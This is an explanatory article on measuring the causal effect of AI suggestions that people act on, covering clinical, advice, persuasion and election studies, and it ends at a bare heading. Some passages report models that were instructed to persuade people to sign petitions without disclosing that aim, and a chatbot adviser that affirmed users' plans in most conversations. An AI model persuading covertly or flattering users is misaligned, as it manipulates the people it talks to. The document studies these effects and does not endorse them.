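# Measuring an AI system's causal contribution when humans carry out its suggestions

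## How a model can act only through people, and what an effect is

Some AI systems act on the world directly, by running code or operating other software, but many affect it only through people. A chatbot might suggest a treatment that a doctor then prescribes, or mention a public meeting that a reader decides to attend. Measuring the system's contribution requires comparing what those people did with what they would have done without it. Statisticians have worked on this general problem since the 1920s, and researchers who evaluate AI have adopted their definitions and most of their methods.

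An intermediary is a person who receives a model's suggestion, decides whether to act on it, and takes any resulting action. An intermediary who passes the model's content or request on to other people is an amplifier.

### The chain from suggestion to outcome

AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, illustrates the steps between a model's suggestion and its effect on a patient. The tool runs a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in the background of the patient's electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model reviews the notes whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, and returns a green, yellow or red signal with a reason and an action to consider. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before going on, but she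 still decides whether to follow the suggestion. She then acts, perhaps by ordering a test or dropping an antibiotic, and the patient recovers or does not. She may also tell a colleague what she learned, so the suggestion may influence the colleague's decisions too. Patients never see the tool, as the medical reference service epocrates noted, so it can help or harm them only through a clinician.

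Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) formalize such a chain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Z records whether the human sees the AI's recommendation, D is the human's decision, and Y is the outcome. Their design assumes that Z affects Y only through D. Under this assumption, a recommendation that doesn't change the decision can't change the outcome, however accurate it is. The assumption can fail if, for example, a judge tells an arrestee what the algorithm recommended, because this may change how the arrestee behaves whatever the judge decides.

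People intervene at every link, starting before the suggestion exists, when they choose what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and let most of them consult one of three models from 2024. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in between 66% and 73%. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message held only part of the necessary information. Participants then dropped many of the good suggestions they received, and fewer than 34.5% of their final answers contained a relevant condition. Similar losses occur outside medicine and with other models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico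 Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to several leading models did far better than novices without, but that the models working alone often beat the novices who had access to them.

An intermediary can also pull the model's suggestion towards what they already think. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly, it gave the charity everything in all 20 tries. When participants talked the decision over with it, it suggested donating an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

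A person who receives a suggestion can simply ignore it. Clinicians used the first version of AI Consult, which they had to open with a button, in only about 60% of visits, and an internal audit found many cases where they ignored correct, usable feedback. More often, people follow some of the advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the redesigned tool in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of them, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

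People are sometimes right to ignore advice, and a good intermediary filters out bad suggestions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at an AI system's answer with its citations, and answer again. Physicians switched to the correct answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and the system was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and the system was wrong. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. How well they filtered depended on how the advice looked to them. When they thought a citation supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support.

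Some influence doesn't show up as a followed suggestion. Among Penda clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which Korom and colleagues attribute to clinicians learning to avoid the alerts.

### Effects, counterfactuals and baselines

A counterfactual is what would have happened if the model's suggestion had been absent or different. The effect is the difference between the outcome with the suggestion and the counterfactual outcome. The baseline is the situation the evaluator compares with the model's presence, such as having no AI, a search engine, another model, or a human adviser.

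The size of an effect depends on the baseline it is measured against. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argued that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if that other cause is only the absence of the first. In the donation experiment, participants gave £25.80 on average after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. The estimated effect of the model's advice is therefore −£4.60 compared with no advice and −£2.50 compared with human advice, though Maier and colleagues could not distinguish either figure from zero.

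The usual notation gives every person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the suggestion and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The effect on one person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect over a group is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average across everyone in the group.

Here is an invented example. A model sends 1,000 people a message urging them to attend a public meeting, and 300 attend. Of those 300, 220 would have come anyway. The count is 300 and the effect is 80. Writing 1 for coming and 0 for staying away, the group breaks down like this:

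| Kind of person (invented figures) | Y(1), with the message | Y(0), without it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes either way | 1 | 1 | 220 |
| Comes only because of the message | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Stays away only because of the message | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays away either way | 0 | 0 | 700 |

So E[Y(1)] is 0.30, E[Y(0)] is 0.22, and the average effect is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A percentage point is a unit for the difference between two percentages. If attendance rises from 22% to 30%, it rises by 8 percentage points, which is a 36% increase relative to the original 22%.

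The zero in the third row is an assumption, since messages can also put people off. If this one had kept away 20 people who would otherwise have come, 240 would have attended without it. Its effect would then be 60 instead of 80, even though there would still be 300 people in the hall, 80 of them there because of the message.

In real decisions, too, people can agree with a recommendation far more often than it changes what they decide. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether a judge at a bail hearing saw a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it and about 70% when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points.

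### The outcome nobody sees

An attendance list from the invented meeting would show 300 names but not which of them were the 80. For each person who got the message, Y(1) was recorded, but Y(0) never happened. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person.

First-hand accounts have the same problem. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinician in Kenya who credits AI Consult with a diagnosis she would have missed on any other day. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She is well placed to judge and may be right, but she is describing what would have happened without AI Consult, which no one observed.

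Measuring the same person twice nearly solves the problem. In the dermatology study, physicians answered each question first without the AI's advice and then with it. Attributing any change in their answers to the advice assumes that a physician who looked again without it would have given the same answer as before. That is plausible for most questions, but less so for hard ones. The method can't be used for a public meeting, which happens only once.

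### Random assignment

Effects are easier to measure for groups than for individuals. In their standard textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine an experimenter who flips a coin as each pedestrian approaches and looks up at the sky if it lands heads. If 55% of pedestrians look up when the experimenter does and 1% do otherwise, the experimenter's looking up raises the share who look up by 54 percentage points. The coin matters because its result is unrelated to who is approaching. If the experimenter looked up only for men, the difference might instead arise because men and women differ in how readily they look up.

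In the meeting example, a lottery splits 2,000 residents into two equal groups, and only the first gets the message. Because the split is random, the groups should have about the same mix of keen and indifferent people. If 30% of the first group and 22% of the second attend, the second group's figure stands in for the first group's missing Y(0). The estimated effect is the difference of 8 percentage points, or 80 of the 1,000 residents who got the message, although the organisers never learn which 80.

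Chance can still make the groups somewhat unequal, so researchers report a range, such as a 95% confidence interval, along with the estimate. If they repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the meeting, with 1,000 people in each group, the interval runs from about 4 to 12 percentage points. With only 100 in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −4 to 20, and the organisers could not rule out that the message had no effect or reduced attendance.

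The Kenyan trial, with nearly 9,700 patients, has an interval of the second sort. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data are compatible with a considerable benefit, no benefit, or a slight harm. Epocrates reported that patient outcomes "didn't budge", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

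A true average effect of zero would not prove Njeri wrong either. Hernán and Robins imagine a family of 20 Greek gods awaiting heart transplants. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died.

### Confounding

Comparisons mislead when people choose for themselves whether to consult a model. Change the invented example so that nobody sends any messages. Instead, 1,000 residents ask a chatbot what is on in town, and it recommends the meeting. Another 1,000 never ask. Of those who asked, 300 attend; of those who did not, 100 attend. The gap is 20 percentage points, and it is tempting to credit the chatbot with all of it. But people who ask what is on already want to go out, and suppose that 220 of them would have found the meeting without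 the chatbot. Then

E[Y(1) | asked] − E[Y(0) | did not ask] = (0.30 − 0.22) + (0.22 − 0.10) = 0.08 + 0.12.

The first bracket is the effect on those who asked. The second is a difference between those who asked and those who didn't that existed before anyone asked. This is confounding, in which another factor, here an appetite for going out, influences both who consults the model and the outcome.

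Confounding can also hide or reverse an effect. In an example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death, yet people who take it die one and a half times as often as those who do not, because doctors prescribe it to patients at high risk. A chatbot that people consult mainly when they are already in trouble could look harmful for the same reason. In workplaces, confounding may well make AI look more helpful than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that staff who adopt AI may be more motivated than their colleagues, or that the firm may have reorganised at the same time. Specialists interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said that if one group happens to contain more practised users of AI, the effect of their skill gets mixed up with the effect of the tool.

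Random assignment deals with all of these at the start of a study, but the groups then have to stay apart. Members of the comparison group may quietly use a chatbot of their own, or hear from people in the other group. Suppose 30 people in the meeting's second group came because friends in the first group told them about it. That group's attendance would rise from 220 to 250, and the subtraction would show an effect of 50, although the message had drawn 80 people from the first group and 30 from the second. Agweyu and colleagues assigned the tool to clinicians instead of to individual patients partly because a clinician who switched between working with it and without it could carry its advice from one patient to the next.

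### Seven questions about one result

"The model got people to the meeting" could be an answer to any of several questions, and they need different evidence.

- Did people follow the advice? In the invented example 300 of 1,000 did what the message asked, whatever their reasons.
- Did the advice change anything? It added 80 people.
- Compared with what? The 80 holds against no message at all. If a printed leaflet would have drawn 60 extra people, the model's advantage over the leaflet is 20. Trials of uplift, meaning how much better people perform with a model than with a stated baseline, measure advantages of this kind.
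- Who gets the credit? Somebody also had to book the hall, and part of a result may occur only when the model's contribution and the human one are both present.
- Did the advice cause this particular event? Suppose the meeting passed a motion by one vote. Whether it would have failed without the message is a question about a single occasion, and an average of 8 percentage points does not settle it.
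- How far did the message spread? Amplifiers might carry it to 50,000 people without adding anyone to the hall.
- What can the model do? One full hall is weak evidence that the model could fill another, in a different town, with less help from the people who live there.

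## Following a suggestion, changing one's mind, and changing the outcome

Uptake is the share of people who do what a model suggested, whether or not the suggestion caused it. In the invented example of the town meeting, uptake was 30%, but only 80 of the 300 people who attended came because of the message. If the organisers called the meeting to save a bus route that the council planned to cut, the final outcome is whether the buses still run a year later. The 80 extra people may or may not have changed that.

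A model can also change what thousands of people do without making any of them better off, if its advice is poor or the action matters less than it seemed to. So an evaluator who has measured uptake still has to find out how much of it the model caused and how the change in behavior affected outcomes.

### The UK advice trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that measured both uptake of advice and a final outcome in the same people. In July 2025, the researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that area of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine versions of a 20-minute text conversation with GPT-4o,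 which OpenAI released in May 2024.

In eight of the versions, GPT-4o discussed a personal problem with the participant. These covered every combination of three settings: whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific and actionable advice, and whether the model could see the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. A smaller model screened GPT-4o's messages for harmful advice, and the system replaced flagged messages before participants saw them.

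Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. At the last session they also reported whether they had followed the advice. About 95% came back, with no sign that the return rate differed between versions, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

Of the participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the controls. The difference is about 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22. The paper's abstract gives only the figure for the advised group, so readers of the abstract alone would probably overestimate the advice's effect.

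For the final outcome, the researchers combined the questionnaires into one well-being score and measured each person's change from their own starting point. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem did slightly worse than the controls, by 0.09. Two to three weeks later the gap was 0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), so no lasting difference was detectable. At follow-up, participants whose chatbot had been given their personal details did a little better than those whose chatbot had not, by 0.05, but no better than people who had chatted about hobbies.

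In each version, roughly 6 to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. Without the control group, the chatbot might also have been blamed for these declines. The rates were much the same among people who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that most of the participants who got worse would have done so anyway.

Because the controls also talked to GPT-4o, the trial compares two kinds of conversation and can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. It also involved a single conversation with a screened model, and most participants raised fairly ordinary problems. Luettgau and colleagues warn against extending the result to vulnerable people or to months of heavy use.

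### What the controls were following

Controls could follow advice because GPT-4o gave them some, at a rate of about 0.4 pieces per exchange, even though its instructions told it to engage with them on their topic and did not mention advice. A control who took up a suggestion about her watercolours could truthfully report that she had followed the advice.

The two groups were answering about different suggestions, so the 59.5% figure is not the share of people who would have done the recommended thing without being told. One participant might have reported whether she had asked her manager for a pay rise, and another whether he had tried a new board game. The 16-point gap shows that people report following advice about their problems more often than advice about their hobbies, but it doesn't show how many requests for a pay rise the model caused. Someone who brings up poor sleep may already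 have resolved to drink less coffee, and will count as a follower if the model then recommends it. At best, the two rates put loose bounds on the chance that a particular person's action depended on the advice.

The number of suggestions could also explain part of the gap. Conversations about personal problems contained more advice than conversations about hobbies, and someone who hears ten suggestions has more chances to act on at least one than someone who hears four, even if each is equally easy to ignore. Among the advised participants, those who received advice at a higher rate were also more likely to say they had followed it, but the researchers did not vary the rate deliberately and caution against a causal reading.

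The study also relies on people's own reports. Participants may misremember what they did, or say what they think the researchers hope to hear. If both groups exaggerated equally, the exaggeration would cancel out in the subtraction. But they may not have, because it is probably more embarrassing to admit doing nothing about a serious problem than to admit ignoring a gardening tip.

The Wisconsin bail trial avoided most of these difficulties because the algorithm made a recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it, and court records showed what the judge decided. In a similar trial of personal advice, researchers could have the model write a suggestion for every participant, show it to a random half, and ask everyone a few weeks later whether they had done that specific thing. The difference in rates between the two halves would estimate how much seeing the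 suggestion caused people to act on it.

The closest comparison in the UK trial is between chatbots with and without access to personal details, since both groups received advice about personal problems. Access was randomised, and it slightly raised the reported rate of following advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. But the model may have given different advice when it knew more about the person, and those suggestions may have been easier to carry out or closer to what participants already planned.

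The distinction between uptake and effect changes how two other findings can be interpreted. Participants were more likely to follow advice that they had rated as surprising. People are unlikely to have been about to do something that had not occurred to them, so uptake of surprising advice is probably better evidence of influence than uptake of obvious advice. Participants also reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, about as often as low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. They may be right, but people facing a big decision may also have been leaning towards it before the conversation, in which case the model could have had little influence on what they did.

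### Being offered advice and acting on it

One possible reason advice did not improve average well-being is that a quarter of recipients did not follow it. At follow-up, recipients who said they had followed the advice had gained 0.11 more on the well-being score than those who said they had not.

This proves little, because followers also gained 0.17 more than non-followers in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. People who like to report that they followed advice may also like to report that it helped. This is the confounding described earlier, and it can enter a randomised trial because participants were randomly assigned a conversation but chose whether to act on it.

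The standard way to avoid this selection bias is to compare everyone who was offered the advice with everyone who was not, regardless of what they did next. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish among students, used this method, so it counted students who had barely opened the app as part of the group that had it. Dropping the inactive students would have left a group of unusually keen ones to compare with a control group that included both keen and indifferent students.

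The result is the effect of being offered the advice. A university deciding whether to give an app to all its students needs this number, because some of them will ignore the advice. A student deciding whether to follow the advice needs the effect of acting on it. If only a few people act on a good suggestion, offering it may have a tiny effect even though acting on it has a large one.

### Dividing one effect by the other

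Under certain assumptions, researchers can calculate the effect of acting on a suggestion from the effect of offering it. In a hypothetical trial, a chatbot talks to 1,000 randomly chosen people about their sleep and suggests a daily walk. Another 1,000 people have no such conversation. A month later, the researchers count how many people in each group walk every day and how many sleep well.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 people | Offered the suggestion | Not offered it | Difference |
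|---|---|---|---|
| Walk daily | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Sleep well | 460 | 400 | 60 |

The suggestion raised walking by 20 percentage points and good sleep by 6. The ratio estimator divides the effect on the outcome by the effect on uptake. Let Z be 1 for people who were offered the suggestion and 0 for the others, D be 1 for people who walk, and Y be 1 for people who sleep well. Then

effect of acting = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0]) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30.

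Walking, on this estimate, raises the chance of sleeping well by 30 percentage points.

The division works because the suggestion got only about 200 of the 1,000 people who received it to walk. Of the other 800, about 300 would have walked anyway and about 500 did not walk even with the suggestion. If the suggestion can affect sleep only by getting people to walk, it cannot have changed sleep for those 800. All 60 extra good sleepers must then be among the 200, and 60 out of 200 is 30%.

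The estimate applies only to those 200 people. People who would have walked anyway may benefit more or less from walking. The calculation also assumes that the suggestion discouraged nobody from walking and that it clearly increased uptake. If the chatbot had raised walking by only 2 points, dividing by 0.02 would turn a small chance difference in sleep between the groups into a very large apparent benefit.

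The most important assumption here is that the offer affects the outcome only through the recommended action. This is doubtful for a conversation with a chatbot, because talking about a problem may calm people or remind them how bad it is. Suppose that 30 of the 60 extra good sleepers slept better because the conversation reassured them. Walking then accounts for the other 30, so its true effect on the 200 is 15 percentage points, but the ratio is still 30.

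In general, if u is the effect on uptake, t is the true effect of acting, and c is the average effect that the conversation has by itself, the total effect on the outcome is t × u + c. Dividing by u gives

ratio = t + c / u.

The error is c / u, so it grows as u shrinks. Each percentage point of direct effect adds 5 points to the ratio if the effect on uptake is 20 points, but adds 20 if the effect on uptake is only 5 points. A conversation that upsets people lowers the ratio and can make good advice look useless or harmful.

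Luettgau and colleagues did not calculate this ratio, and it would be hard to interpret. Dividing the follow-up difference in well-being, −0.02, by the difference in reported following, 0.16, gives about −0.12. Dividing the ends of the well-being interval by 0.16 gives a range from roughly −0.43 to 0.25, even before allowing for uncertainty about uptake. A more serious problem is that well-being already differed by 0.09 straight after the conversation, before anyone could have acted on the advice, so the conversation itself must have affected people. That effect may have worn off by the follow-up, but the data can't confirm it. The difference in reported following is also suspect, because the two groups were reporting on different suggestions.

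Partly followed suggestions cause a similar problem. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult only partly followed more than half of the reviewed red alerts. If an evaluator counted only full compliance as following, an alert that led a clinician to order one of two recommended tests could help a patient without being counted in the denominator, which would make the ratio too large.

The method is more credible when the suggestion is brief and the person whose outcome matters never sees it. A one-line alert to a doctor can affect a patient in few ways except through what the doctor does. When researchers measure the well-being of the same person who had a 20-minute conversation with the AI, the conversation could have affected it in many ways besides changing what that person did.

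### Opinions as stand-ins for actions

Final outcomes are often slow to arrive or expensive to track, and some are private, so evaluators can use a surrogate measure, something easier to measure than the outcome they care about. Studies of AI persuasion have mostly used opinions as the surrogate, asking people how much they agree with a policy or how they intend to vote. A prominent experiment on voter persuasion by Lin and colleagues did not measure actual voting, which an expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain listed among its limits.

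An evaluator can use a surrogate to compare messages or models only if whatever moves the surrogate more also moves the outcome more. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome across people doesn't guarantee this. For example, people who support a petition are more likely to sign it than people who oppose it, but a message that increases support may not produce signatures. It might only make opponents neutral, and neutral people rarely sign petitions.

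Ratings of persuasiveness and donations sometimes move together. In two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), people rated charity appeals written by language models as more persuasive than appeals written by humans, and they also gave more money in response to them. But in the £97 lottery experiment, Maier and colleagues found that participants' donations did not detectably differ between AI and human advice, even though they rated the AI's advice as much more convincing. The difference in ratings was about nine-tenths of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread).

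The AI's messages in those conversations suggest a possible explanation. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone. Participants also judged advisers who agreed with them to be less manipulative. An adviser who endorses someone's plan may well seem convincing but gives them no reason to change it. Ratings of how convincing advice was may therefore partly measure how pleasant it was to hear.

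Knowledge can also fail as a surrogate for the outcome. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot called BallotBot, which could draw on the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums, and gave others a conventional digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions about the measures, but had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or which way. Their better answers would count as a success if the aim were to inform voters, but would be misleading as evidence about the referendum results.

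Even a measured choice can be a surrogate for another choice. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a catalogue of e-books, in some cases with a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles, and chose one to receive. The researchers then offered them a dollar instead of the book. They recorded separately whether people picked a sponsored book and whether they turned down the dollar, because a person can follow a recommendation for something she would not give up a dollar to keep.

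### The petition experiments

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether opinions can stand in for actions. It reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the welfare of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition, then had a text conversation with an AI model that lasted about seven minutes on average. The models included GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second.

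The researchers had instructed the model to persuade about four-fifths of participants to sign, without revealing that this was its aim. With the rest, it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants then rated their support again and had the chance to sign. Signing meant opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and pressing a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

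This design avoids the main weakness of the advice trial because people in both groups could take the same action, and a website recorded whether they did. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, net of anyone they put off signing.

The conversations changed other actions as well. In the first experiment, participants could give part of a bonus of up to £4 to the organisation, and those who had talked with a persuasive model gave an extra 4.9% of it. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave their donation with the organisation when they could switch it to another charity. They clicked slightly more in a tedious task that raised money for the organisation, but this result was no longer statistically significant when a single petition about child poverty was excluded.

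Support for the petitions also rose, by an average of 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. From the averages alone, a reader might conclude that the models had changed people's minds and that this led them to sign.

The comparison between kinds of conversation does not fit that account. The first experiment had 15 combinations of AI model and persuasive instructions, and the researchers estimated the effect of each on support and on signing. If support were a good surrogate, the combinations that raised it most would also have produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. It was 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

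These correlations are weaker evidence than they may look. With 15 data points, a 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. Each data point is also an estimate with its own error, which tends to pull a correlation towards zero. The results show that support does not predict signing near-perfectly, but they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues write that they found no evidence of a correlation, which is a weaker claim than saying there is none.

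#### The information prompt

Stronger evidence comes from instructing the model to give people new facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue, which the researchers did in both experiments. Earlier studies had found this to be the most effective way for AI to change political opinions. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. But it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions.

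In the second experiment, it was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, as these effects on signing show.

| Strategy in the second experiment | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model choosing among them | +23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to sign | +21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | +20.6 |
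| Facts and evidence about the issue | +16.2 |

A campaign that picked its strategy from an opinion survey could thus have chosen the one that produced the fewest signatures, about 75 fewer per 1,000 people than the combined strategy. A safety evaluator who measured only opinions would have passed some of the eight strategies as ineffective because they did not measurably change opinions, even though every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points.

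Facts still increased signing by 16.2 points, a large effect, but they did not have the advantage over other strategies that they had in changing opinions. The eight strategies differed much less in their effects on signing than in their effects on opinion. Similarly, conversations in which people reported learning more had larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but the correlations with effects on signing were −0.15 and −0.16, again from very few data points.

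#### Who changed their minds and who signed

Hackenburg and colleagues also split participants by how much they had supported the petition beforehand. The effects on signing were concentrated among strong supporters, and the effects on opinion among everyone else. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people want, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already want. The AI models seem to have persuaded and mobilised largely different people.

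An invented example with 100 supporters and 100 sceptics of a petition shows how this could produce the pattern in the experiments. A conversation full of facts makes the sceptics much more favourable, but few of them sign. It also gets 20 extra supporters to sign who had not got round to it. Another conversation, about when and how to sign, leaves the sceptics unmoved but gets 30 extra supporters to sign. The factual conversation changes opinions more but produces fewer signatures. Both conversations have a real effect, but measuring opinions would miss almost all of the effect on the supporters, whose opinions had little room to improve.

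That last point means the result could come from the rating scale, since someone who starts near the top can't rise much. The researchers checked for this ceiling effect and concluded that it does not explain the split between supporters and others. However, the split came from an exploratory analysis, which is more likely than a planned one to pick up a chance pattern. The comparison between information and other strategies has firmer support, because the researchers registered it before the second experiment.

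The extra signatures came mostly from sympathisers, some of whom might have signed the same petition a month later when a friend or the charity asked them. The experiments show only who signed by the end of the session, so they can't show how many of those signatures would have been given later without the model.

### From the paid survey to the field

Hackenburg and colleagues concede two main limits. They paid participants, so the AI had several minutes of attention that a stranger's message would rarely get, and they doubt that such engagement would be easy to get on a large scale. The actions also took little effort. Signing a petition requires only a minute and an email address, and the researchers do not assume that the same methods would persuade people to get vaccinated or change their diet.

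If the aim is to change a law, a signature is itself a surrogate outcome. The experiments did not measure whether any petition succeeded or whether the new signatories opened any emails afterwards. Participants also acted within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. When they offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on these people's donations.

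Outside the laboratory, getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them, and a chatbot can't persuade someone who never starts a conversation with it. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments in which persuasion by chatbot cost an estimated $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The same research found that traditional methods currently work better at scale.

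During a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided. The messages supported the candidate Chris Taylor and invited voters to put questions to an AI assistant. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied. That is a response rate of about 1%, whereas nearly everyone in the petition experiments completed their conversation.

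The 10,000 replies measure uptake, since the texts asked people to reply. The number of votes affected could be lower or higher. Some people who talked to the assistant would have voted for Taylor anyway, and some who never replied may have voted because the text reminded them of the election.

Ordinary campaign texts, which didn't use AI, raised turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points compared with no messages, or about 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. The petition experiments found effects 50 to 80 times as large. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition online, and people can delete a text without reading it, so the difference is weak evidence of whether AI is more persuasive than an ordinary text.

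A campaign could measure its own effect by withholding the texts from a random group of voters and comparing turnout in the public records, which show who voted but not for whom. Detecting a small effect would require a very large group. If turnout were around 50% and the campaign split 1.1 million voters evenly, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.19 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.25 points from zero.

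## Compared with what: baselines and uplift trials

A campaign that withholds its text messages from a random group of voters learns how much the texts raise turnout compared with sending nothing. If it would otherwise have spent the money on door-knocking, it also needs to know which of the two brings out more voters. Both comparisons can be correct and still give very different numbers for the same texts.

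Uplift is the advantage that a model gives people over a stated baseline. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised trial in which one group can use the model and another has only the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several conflicting uses of the term. RAND, a US research organisation, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute uses it for the help AI might give to people planning harm. OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, which need not involve human users.

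The word "uplift" suggests an improvement, which a trial may not find. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a trial with 2,379 students at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities, so the tutor may have replaced work that would have taught them more.

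### One model, several uplifts

Suppose researchers ask residents to write a legally valid objection to the council's plan to cut the bus route, and randomly assign them different kinds of help. Of those given a new AI model, 60% succeed.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Succeed with the baseline | Succeed with the new model | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5% | 60% | 55 |
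| Internet search | 35% | 60% | 25 |
| The developer's previous model | 52% | 60% | 8 |
| A rival's current model | 59% | 60% | 1 |

A charity that works with people who have no internet access would use the first row. A government that wants to know whether chatbots have changed what ordinary people can do would use the second, since most people could already search the web. The developer would use the third to decide whether the new model needs stronger safeguards than the last one.

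A regulator considering whether to restrict only this model needs the last row. It measures replaceability, the degree to which another tool or person would have supplied the same help. If one chatbot refuses to write a campaign plan, the user may get one from another.

The last row becomes misleading if every developer relies on it. The rival could compare its own model with the new one and also report no uplift. Each company could then conclude that its product makes no difference, even though only 35% of residents would succeed without any chatbots.

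Even a baseline of "no AI" includes some technology. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A trial of Copilot therefore measures what it adds to the tools programmers already used, and readers need to know what those tools were to interpret the result.

### The Active Site trial

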